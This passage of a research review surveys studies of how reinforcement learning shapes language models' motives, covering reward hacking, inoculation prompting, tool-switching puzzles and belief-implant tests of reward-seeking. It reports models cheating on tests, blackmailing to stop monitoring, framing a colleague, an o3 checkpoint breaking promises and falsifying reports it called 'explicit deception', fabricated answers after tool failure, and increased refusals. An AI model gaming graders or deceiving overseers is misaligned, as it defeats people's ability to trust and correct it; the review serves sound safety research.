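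They scored the results on ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that held long conversations with the model. The other two were staged dilemmas. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that monitors AI. In the other, it could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. Misalignment scores rose as the models learned to cheat on the tests, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

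The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that also said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". This technique, called inoculation prompting, permits a bad behaviour during training and removes the permission afterwards. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never cheated. The rewarded behaviour was similar in both conditions, but how misaligned the model became depended on whether the prompt had presented cheating as acceptable.

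This is the best evidence here that similar rewarded actions can produce different dispositions. It doesn't show that identical outputs hid different motives, because the prompts differed. A model that cheats after being told that cheating is allowed is arguably just following instructions, and a researcher could see that from the prompt.

Other replications are less clear. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models cheated consistently but showed misalignment inconsistently, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Prompting the models to cheat produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of what Jose and Stastny found. In a discussion of the results, the team agreed that low rates and wide error bars made this part of the experiment hard to interpret.

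Some evidence also suggests that permission may hide a disposition instead of preventing it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated in nearly all of their training attempts when the prompt pointed to a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that line. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation prompting was one of the methods that left models with no misalignment on standard tests but misaligned when a prompt contained cues from their training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived the suppressed behaviour most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the permission had produced. The similarity between internal states predicted the revival better than the similarity between the prompts' wording did.

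Inoculation prompting is meant to make the model cheat out of obedience, so that training strengthens obedience and not the pursuit of reward. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) raises the worry that training might still strengthen the pursuit of reward, and teach the model to show it only in certain contexts. The two outcomes would look the same in ordinary tests.

Asking the model doesn't establish whether its motivations have changed, either. Jose and Stastny trained another version on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. Before RL, this model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating answers. After the same RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated with neither the documents nor permission, even though one would expect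 cheating to corrupt a model with these views less. The documents had raised misalignment somewhat before any RL, mainly in the blackmail test, but the gap remained without that test.

Jose and Stastny think the documents changed what the model professed without breaking an association from pretraining between cheating and bad character. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, it persisted through RL, and models that learned to cheat also relied more on consequences in their ethical reasoning. They tested only one model and one set of problems, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, a pretrained link between traits can survive RL and still do harm, because rewarding one habit can also change the rest of a model's character.

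### When narrow sampling freezes a motive and when it locks in an accident

In the toy model, the ratio between two equally rewarded motives shifts only while the model still fails sometimes. A model that already passes 98% of the time and starts with a 1.5 ratio of helping the user to pleasing the grader reaches only about 1.7 when its failure rate has halved to 1%. The model that began by failing half the time had reached 4.8 at the same 1% failure rate. If the motives are equally rewarded, RL should therefore change them least on tasks the model already passes almost every time, which are also the tasks where RL teaches the least.

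A motive is also likely to persist if it dominates from the start and can earn the full reward, because competing motives hardly ever appear in the rollouts. Mistral's persona runs suggest how strong this initial advantage can be. But they revealed a character that nobody had asked for or knew to look for, and preserving a model's initial motives helps only if developers know what those motives are.

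Training is more likely to settle on a motive by chance when several motives are about equally common, the reward can't tell them apart, and each update relies on a few samples. Early luck favors one motive, and the loss of variety then makes its advantage permanent. In Jose and Stastny's runs, the models trained on synthetic documents became more misaligned while learning to cheat, but their misalignment stayed flat once they cheated on nearly every attempt. Jose and Stastny attribute this plateau to GRPO's vanishing advantages. A model in that state looks very stable, as would a model whose original motives had survived intact.

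Sampling more attempts reduces the effect of chance on which common motives training strengthens, but it also makes rare motives more likely to appear. A motive that starts at 1 in 100,000 attempts would probably not appear in a run of 10,000, but it is almost certain to appear in a run of a million. If it receives more reward than the others, training can then begin to strengthen it.

A single finished model can't show which of these histories it had. Training several copies from the same starting point with different random seeds would be more informative, if they were then compared in situations where the candidate motives lead to different behavior, as in the test with switched hints. If all the copies act like the starting model there, its motives have probably survived. If the copies differ from each other despite equal training scores, their motives depended on chance, and a low KL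 divergence in any one of them would have been misleading evidence that its motives were unchanged.

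## Whether trained models switch when a familiar action fails

A model's motives are hard to observe, but a researcher can count how often it gives up a familiar action that has stopped working. Agents often have to decide whether to do this, as when a coding agent calls a library function the way programmers did in its pretraining data and the call fails. The cause could be a typo, a flaky test or a new version of the library, and only a new version is a reason to abandon the familiar call.

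RL might make an agent persist longer with a familiar action after it fails, because that action earns most of the rewards in training. It might also make the agent quicker to switch, because switching at the right moment earns a reward too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built their key-and-hammer puzzles to test which happens. In these puzzles, they could calculate how strongly pretraining favours the familiar action and how many ambiguous failures should be enough to abandon it. Nobody knows either of these exactly for an ordinary language model.

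### How many failures should be enough

In each puzzle, one to three obstacles block the way out of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. If the obstacle is a locked chest, the key normally works 80% of the time. If the rule has changed, only the hammer works, and it always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the model can't tell from one failure whether it was unlucky or the rule has changed. This makes the puzzle harder than the reversal tasks that psychologists give to rats, in which the correct choice is usually rewarded every time.

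Let ν be the share of chests whose rule has changed. A changed lock defeats the key every time, while a normal lock defeats it *k* times in a row with probability 0.2^*k*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rule has changed, after *k* failures, is

*b*(*k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^*k*).

If the player has only one attempt left, the hammer will work with probability *b* and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − *b*). The hammer is the better bet when *b* is greater than 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. For a rule that has changed in 5% of chests:

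| Failures of the key | Probability that the rule has changed (and the hammer will work) | Probability that the key will work next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% |

An ideal player therefore tries the key twice and then uses the hammer. The 44% threshold applies only to a last attempt, so during RL the researchers set a limit of four to seven moves on each game. Picking up both tools, using the right one and leaving takes four moves, so a seven-move limit allows three failures.

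### When the model already tries the hammer

The researchers trained small language models from scratch, most of them with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games each. In these games, a scripted player switched to the hammer with probability *b*. The models learned to hedge in the same way. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they gave the hammer 22% of the two tools' combined probability after one failure and 56% after two.

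A player that wants to get out should never use the hammer after one failure and always use it after two, so hedging loses reward. RL moved the models towards this policy, cutting their use of the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raising it from 56% to 77% after two. When the rule changes 30% of the time, the hammer is the better choice after just one failure, and RL raised its use in that case from 67% to 84%. On new puzzles, RL closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

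So RL doesn't make a model repeat a familiar action after it fails merely because that action wins most often. But the RL puzzles contained changed locks at the same rate as the pretraining games, so the models were rewarded for switching during training. A change that first appears after training would be a harder test.

### When the model almost never tries the hammer

To make switching rare, the researchers mixed in games played by a second scripted player, which kept using the key until it had failed four times, too late to help in the short games used for RL. They tested seven levels of switching. In the pretraining games, the players chose the hammer in 1 of every 23 decisions that followed two failures at the highest level, and in 1 of 23,000 at the lowest. The team ran RL 30 times at each level, using ten starting models and groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts.

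At the highest level, 21 of the 30 runs learned to switch, compared with 10 at about 1 in 115. At 1 in 232 and below, no run learned to switch, and RL made the models even less likely to use the hammer, because using the key still opened most chests and earned rewards.

The puzzles covered nine pairs of obstacles and tools. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the pairs, 53 learned to switch for all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The successful runs seem to have learned a general skill of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the pairs during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A disposition may therefore become common even in a situation where RL never rewarded it.

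### Counting the groups that succeed

Near the boundary, one run could learn to switch while another with the same settings did not. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About one run in ten learned to switch when that number was 10, half did when it was about 35, and about nine in ten did when it was 80.

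The count starts from *q*, the probability that in a single attempt at a problem the model switches after two or three failures and wins. The pass@k formula converts *q* into the chance that a group contains at least one such success, and adding up these chances over the run gives the expected number of successful groups. A rough calculation shows why larger groups did worse. Only 5% of the chests have changed locks, and only half of the move limits leave room for two failures and a switch, so the hammer can win this way in about one problem in 40. Suppose *q* is 5% for those problems and every run has 102,400 attempts in total.

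| Attempts per group | Problems in the run | Problems where a switch can win | Expected successful groups if *q* = 5% | Runs that actually learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 640 | 119 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 160 | 90 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 40 | 38 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 |

The last column gives measured results for models that had seen the switch most often. A group of 256 almost always finds the hammer when the hammer can win, but the run contains only about ten such problems.

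Models can learn to switch from repeated problems. All ten runs did so when the same 400 problems appeared eight times each, with 256 attempts each time. Repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same. With groups of four and a rarer switch, 6 of 10 runs learned to switch when each problem appeared once, and all 10 did when each appeared 32 or 64 times. Practice on a problem made success on that problem more likely the next time. The count omits this effect because it is based only on the model's abilities before RL.

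With a larger budget, RL can also learn a switch that it seemed unable to discover. At the 1-in-232 level, where every run had failed, the team gave runs four and eight times as many attempts. The count predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would learn to switch, and 15 did. For a switch ten times rarer, it predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of learning it. A longer run could also learn a rare cheat this way.

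RL had made the models more likely to persist with a failing action, but this effect was not permanent either. After further training, 21 of 30 runs that had failed to learn the switch went on to learn it. Fresh runs of the same length succeeded in 9 of 10 cases, but chance could explain the difference. Splitting one training budget into eight separate restarts from the original model worked less well than continuing a single run. Only 3 of 10 sets of restarts contained a run that learned, compared with 9 of 10 single long runs that did.

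In all twelve variations of the training recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems. A strong KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, raised the number of successful groups a run needed by about half, so it also slows the learning of a useful new response. Models with between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters showed no detectable difference.

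Even the largest of these models is tiny, and all of them learned from games in an artificial language of 108 words. The experiments cover only one kind of conflict, in which a model's own action fails, and one family of RL methods. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe.

The team took only a first look at a model with ordinary pretraining, OLMo-3-7B, using published versions from several stages of its training. Later versions switched more readily after a failure than earlier ones. The final version switched after one failure 95% of the time when pretraining had linked the obstacle only weakly to its usual tool, and 74% of the time when the link was strong. The training stages include supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so RL may not be responsible for the change. The final version also won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid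 replies, so the researchers couldn't run RL on it in their puzzles.

### When the task changes but the old action still works

For larger models, the most direct evidence comes from *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They stopped an agent partway through a task and replaced the task description with one that made the next recorded action wrong. On a shopping page, for example, the recorded action might select blue when the new task is to choose red. The rest of the prompt, including the history of earlier actions, stayed the same. This resembles the devaluation test for language models more than it resembles the puzzles, because the old action still works but the user no longer wants the result.

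The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 458 such cases before and after GRPO and counted how often it still took the old action. They trained it separately in three simulated environments. They also tried a modified form of RL that took some low-scoring attempts, paired each with a different task, and made the model less likely to give that response there too.

| Environment | Before RL (%) | After ordinary RL (%) | After modified RL (%) |
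|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 1.4 | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| ScienceWorld, simple experiments | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 10.0 | 34.8 | 28.4 |

Ordinary RL made the model keep using the old action more often in all three environments. The model's attention mechanism also put less weight on the task description and more on the current observation.

Some of the increase could come from competence, because a model that has learned to give well-formed, sensible actions may produce the recorded action more often whatever the task is. A fairer measure of habit would divide these percentages by how often the model takes the same action when the task still calls for it. The modified RL reduced persistence while raising success on unfamiliar kinds of task, which suggests that competence isn't the whole explanation. In ALFWorld, success rose from 46.7% with ordinary RL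 to 59.4% with the modified RL.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can have the same effect as RL. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model this way, persistence reached 21.1% in ALFWorld and 10.2% in ScienceWorld but fell slightly, to 8.6%, in WebShop. In one case, a larger fine-tuned model correctly restated that its task was to put two cellphones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

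*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that both RL and fine-tuning on about 40,000 mathematics problems made models better at reasoning, but neither made them better at following instructions. The instructions didn't change partway through a task, so this is weaker evidence about rigidity.

### When a tool fails or has nothing new to offer

RL can also reduce repetition. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call and get exactly the same result. Their main agent, built on Qwen3-8B, did this at least once in 57.3% of tasks in CodeGym, a set of problems that take many tool calls to solve. They then trained the agent with several versions of GRPO.

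| Training | Groups with a learning signal | Tasks with a repeated call |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.3% |
| Reward for choosing the exact correct action | 2.7% | 52.7% |
| Partial credit for nearly correct actions | 5.3% | 49.3% |
| Partial credit and more varied sampling | 20.5% | 32.7% |
| Penalty for each repeated call | – | 15.0% |

With the first reward, nearly every group of attempts received identical scores, so the model had little to learn from. The small fall in repetition could be chance. The most informative comparison is between partial credit alone and partial credit with more varied sampling, because both used the same type of reward. More exploration within each problem produced almost four times as many useful groups and a large fall in repetition. This fits the puzzle experiments, but success rates barely changed, and none of these rewards depended on completing the whole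 task.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, found a more mixed effect when tools broke. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to look up places and prices in a simulated database. At test time, one tool returned an error, but another could do the same job. The agent scores 1 if it stops calling the broken tool after one failure, and each further call divides the score by about 2.7. After RL, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.44 when the distance calculator failed, but fell from 0.80 to 0.52 when the map search failed and from 0.58 to 0.15 when the price tool failed.

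With a broken tool, the trained agent still answered between 54% and 76% of questions correctly, while the original model answered 21% to 25%. When the feedback named a replacement tool, the agent usually switched at once. It had more trouble with ambiguous failures, such as an empty result, and adapted to them less well as training went on. A version trained on demonstrations did worse, scoring between 0.01 and 0.21 when a tool returned an error.

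When no working tool remained, the RL-trained agent often noted that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed on the assumption that every problem had a solution. This failure differs from the usual perseveration because the agent recognises the change, but it still follows a rule that made sense only in training.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that RL made language models explore more. The tasks included bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Exploring increases reward in these games, so the finding matches the puzzle results for models that already tried the hammer often enough for RL to reward it.

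### Repetition with causes other than RL

Many agents get stuck with no evidence that RL is the cause, so the comparisons above depend on testing the same model before and after RL. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that adding a failed tool call and its error message to the transcript made six small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat that call. Among four possible actions, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

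The model repeated failed calls mainly because it copied their text. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, most of the effect remained, and the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of it. Replacing that text with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then faced the same prompt that had led to the mistake.

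Forgetting also matters in long tasks, because developers often shorten an agent's history to fit the amount of text the model can process. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the untrained agent repeated itself in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and 57.3% with a summary. The way an agent plans can also affect how often it repeats itself. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash repeated identical calls in 30% to 45% of tasks on two question-answering tests when it chose one step at a time. When it planned all its steps in advance, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%.

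Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested four larger models on scheduling tasks in which three groups of tools did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and which one changed without warning during a session. After a change, GPT-5.5 called the same combination of groups on every turn in only 9% of the periods examined, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 66% for both MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The models differ in too many ways for RL to be the obvious explanation for these differences.

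Some of the rigidity disappeared when Ye instructed the models to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. Without this instruction, when a previously unreliable group became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 left it out on 18% of turns and DeepSeek on 36%. The instruction reduced both figures to zero, so these two models could switch but didn't always do so by default. Gemini's figure fell only from 61% to 52%, and MiMo's rose from 34% to 44%.

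## Whether more varied training improves motivations

An agent that keeps calling a broken tool may have trained only on tasks where the tools worked. The obvious remedy is to add tasks where they break. A similar remedy, moving the coin in a few training levels, worked in CoinRun.

Adding tasks doesn't counter reward-seeking in the same way, because every RL task has a grader. It could produce a model that adapts well to new tasks but stops serving users whenever their wishes differ from the grader's standards.

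### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models this worry mathematically. It starts from the point that RL doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. In the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every training environment without ever representing the idea of reward.

The essay sorts a model's attempts into two kinds. In some, the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusion. In the rest it relies on local skill, which means rules of thumb that work in one environment and may not transfer to others. If *p* is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the grader, the average reward in an environment is

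*p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *l*,

where *s* is the average reward of the attempts that reason about the grader and *l* is the average reward of the others. The difference *s* − *l* is the skill gap. A coding model that is new to a kind of task might have a positive gap, because asking what the tests probably check helps before it has learned anything about the task itself.

Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so at *p* = 1% the local skill gets 99 times as much practice as reward-seeking. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a positive skill gap and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without a gap if the model gets better at it quickly enough, a property the essay calls learnability.

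Practice in one environment can affect behaviour in another, and this transfer is how adding environments changes whether training favours reward-seeking. If skill at reasoning about the grader transfers much better than local skill, every added environment favours reward-seeking. If skill at reasoning about the grader transfers only about as well as the inclination to use it, more environments favour reward-seeking only when reward-seeking already earns more reward or the model learns it very fast.

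### How many environments it takes

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each training step raises the log-odds of reasoning about the grader by *p*(1 − *p*) times the skill gap, which is the approximate growth rule for GRPO. Assume the gap is 0.2 in every new environment and closes after 100 training steps in that environment, once the local skill has caught up. Assume also that the inclination to reason about the grader transfers completely between environments, but local skills don't transfer at all.

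Suppose the model initially reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts and the developer can run 600 training steps. If all 600 are in one environment, this reasoning has an advantage for only the first 100, and its share of attempts rises to 1.2%. If the developer divides the same 600 steps among six environments, the reasoning has an advantage throughout, and its share reaches nearly 90%. This is because the model spends more of its training in environments where it has no good local skill yet.

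The rarer an inclination is at the start, the more environments it needs to become common. With 100 steps in each environment, reasoning about the grader reaches half of all attempts after 6 environments if it starts at 1%, after 51 if it starts at 0.1%, and after 501 if it starts at 0.01%. *Physics of RL* calls this number of environments the critical diversity. In its simulations, the critical diversity also rose as the starting share fell, following nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held with up to 10,000 environments, which varied in how similar they were and how well the model did in them at first, but only if reward-seeking earned more on average and transferred at least as well as local skill.

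In December 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It measures the separate training pressures behind a change in a trait, and the team verified it across several RL pipelines. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model, but the two aren't fully independent, because the framework's first author, Teun van der Weij, had commented on drafts of *Physics of RL*. The framework could also account correctly for the changes in a run while its prediction about variety was wrong. Training copies of one model with equal compute on different numbers of environments would test that prediction directly.

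### What the toy model leaves out

*Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, puts reward-seeking on a single scale, and adds up transfers between environments as if they never interacted. It also assumes that local skill doesn't help a model that is reasoning about the grader, but a model that has learned to debug will debug better whatever its motive. The essay notes that allowing for this would make reward-seeking easier to reach, so this simplification works against its hypothesis.

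One commenter on the essay objected that reasoning about the grader may depend on skill at the particular task. A model that correctly guesses that the tests cover leap years still has to write code that handles them, and it might gain more reward by improving at dates than by improving at guessing what the tests cover. Another commenter thought that motives tied to a particular context could make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. In either case, the skill gap might be small or negative, and adding environments would then do little to encourage reward-seeking.

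Reward-seeking also isn't the only thing that is useful across many tasks. One commenter gave the example of arithmetic, and a disposition to help the user is another, since nearly every task has a user. If graders reward exactly what users want, a model gains nothing by thinking about the grader instead of the user, and varied training could strengthen helpfulness just as well. The risk shown in the toy model applies most to training in which graders have flaws that a model can anticipate, and such flaws are hard to avoid when developers build thousands of environments.

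A broadly adaptable model could also have goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may reinforce any simple goal that applies everywhere, and describes an "influence-seeker" that aims to keep shaping the AI's behaviour and would give up reward to do so. A developer who notices a reward-seeker and trains against signs of reward-seeking could end up with an influence-seeker, which is harder to spot.

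Developers might instead try to lower the starting share. Puria suggests removing information about specific RL environments from a model's training data, so the model is less likely to recognise a task as one where it can look for a score. Puria is more wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Models' over-literal compliance currently seems mostly limited to automated graders, and a model that couldn't tell when it was facing one might start treating people the same way.

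### Giving o3 opposite beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what real models believed about the grader to test whether RL makes them more reward-seeking.

The team fine-tuned models on invented news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim about one party's preference. They didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

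Instilling one belief wasn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might start using them because it infers that users like them too. The team therefore gave each model two beliefs that conflicted, and trained a second copy with the beliefs reversed. One copy learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and the other learned the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

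(rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't).

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap, and one that sides with users has a negative gap.

To check the method, the team trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The team attributes this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

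They then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a single RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during RL. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to any belief about authority. The growth was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on others, including realistic agentic exercises.

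Coding style is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
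|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning stated that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would run unit tests. It called the plan "explicit deception", and the model then carried it out.

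Unlike an overtrained rat, the late checkpoint changed its behaviour when the reward changed. A habit of finishing tasks at any cost would have persisted after the grader stopped rewarding it, but promise-breaking fell to 9%, even though leadership now wanted the task finished. By the standards of a devaluation test, this behaviour is flexible and directed at the grader's approval. It is still brittle in the sense that matters for safety, because the model's honesty depends on a belief about who is grading and what they reward.

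Both sets of documents reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably by making honesty more prominent, so the gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but Højmark and colleagues found that these explanations did not account for the change. Counting how often the two checkpoints mentioned graders would not have revealed the change, because both did so in 30% to 32% of transcripts on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking.

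These experiments compared different amounts of RL, not narrow training with varied training. A longer run can also expose a model to more tasks, so the experiments can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. Højmark and colleagues give a reason to doubt that variety would eliminate reward-seeking. Moving the coin worked in CoinRun because it created levels where running to the end no longer earned reward. No training task can make reward-seeking fail in this way, because a model that correctly predicts the grader earns high reward on every task.

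### No such effect in Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RL, but the effect did not replicate.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways that could matter. The o3 checkpoints came from an RL run without safety training, while Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning before RL. If those stages made helping the user the dominant motive, RL would have had less reward-seeking to strengthen, which would fit the conservative view.

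Olmo 3 may also have had too little RL. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL on the same data. The version with more RL said about twice as often that it might be in an evaluation. Noticing a test doesn't imply wanting to please the grader, but a reward-seeker has to notice that grading is possible, and this ability was still growing late in Olmo's training.

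The method is a less likely explanation, though it can't be ruled out. vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, while Højmark's team retrained all of o3's weights. But Højmark's team also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b, and the method worked there. After Redwood Research trained a version of that model to exploit flawed rewards, it showed an average gap of 86 points in one coding feature, up from 33 in the original model. Similar training of Kimi K2.5, another open model, raised the gap only from 2 points to 15. Models seem to differ greatly in how much reward-seeking they start with and how much they acquire. The method also requires the model to recall implanted beliefs while working on a task, and recall was low on some tasks even in the original study.

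The Olmo result is evidence against the idea that any RL with verifiable rewards produces a reward-seeker. But it is limited evidence about the effect of more varied training, because vigji, like Højmark's team, compared stages of one training run and didn't change the mix of tasks.

### Rewarding good traits

If varied training strengthens whatever disposition earns reward in many settings, developers could try to make that disposition a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI and reported the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026). They had a language model write realistic conversations, each calling for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or care about irreversible harm, in one of 12 domains. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter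 before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. Each conversation came with its own criteria for judging the answer. In this case, a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain and offers a small, reversible alternative.

The team replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained with the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone. They also ran three variations.

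| Conversations in the added 5% | What the grader rewarded | Result compared with standard RL |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | Good traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
| All except health and science | Good traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Good traits | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health |
| All domains | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 representative evaluations |

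The 53 evaluations, which other researchers had mostly built for other purposes, covered deception, scheming, reward hacking and health advice. Scores rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. The improvement carried over from health conversations to code. On impossible programming tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

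The reward seems to have mattered more than the variety of the added tasks. The same varied conversations had no significant effect when the grader rewarded general helpfulness, while conversations from a single domain had broad effects when it rewarded good traits. However, the other 95% of every run was the standard RL mixture, so the single-domain result isn't evidence that narrow training is enough.

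The trait-trained model also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations compared with 1.5%. Refusals don't explain most of its improvement, because it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team looked only at questions that both models had answered.

The new behaviour was also harder to undo with a prompt. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt described a careful adviser, so the training hadn't made the model less responsive to prompts in general.

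The team then fine-tuned a trait-trained model to give dangerous medical advice. Its health advice got much worse, but its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through RL. The difference may therefore come from RL in general rather than from the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that if enough RL entrenches whatever character a model has, it could lock in a bad one just as firmly.

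### A good trait or a good guess about the grader

The o3 experiments suggest another explanation for these results. Rewarding honesty in thousands of conversations could teach a model to be honest, or only that graders reward honesty. A model that had learned only what graders reward would also do well on alignment evaluations, because they are graded tests. The control run doesn't exclude this explanation, since a model seeking reward would also have behaved differently once the grader switched to rewarding general helpfulness.

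The team addressed part of this problem by looking at 16 evaluations built from real user conversations, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. The smaller gain could mean that part of the improvement depended on recognising a test, or only that ordinary conversations leave less room to improve. A sharper test would be to give copies of the trait-trained model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark's team did with o3, and check whether the copies that believe graders reward deception stay honest.

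In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) released the trained models and data from an open replication, so others can now try this. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps of GRPO, with 32 prompts per step and 16 attempts at each prompt. The model improved on the same kinds of trait in new domains and on separate alignment tests, and it resisted harmful personas better. The effects were much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach those models much, or that the models had less room to improve.

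### Which kind of variety each study changed

None of this work changed how varied a model's attempts at a single problem were, so it is relevant to only one of the two meanings of "little exploration".

| Study | Variety across problems | Exploration within a problem | Amount of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics of RL* (simulation) | Changed | Represented only by the starting share of reward-seeking | Run until behaviour settled |
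| Højmark and colleagues | Not changed deliberately | Not changed | Changed |
| vigji | Not changed deliberately | Not changed | Changed |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Changed for 5% of the data | Not changed | Equal in the main comparisons |

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' work with keys and hammers comes closest to testing both. They varied how a fixed budget was split between the number of problems and the number of attempts per problem. But all the problems were the same kind of puzzle, and the researchers measured whether a model switched tools, not what it was trying to achieve. Experiments that made sampling more varied, such as the one in which agents repeated fewer tool calls, also measured actions rather than motives.

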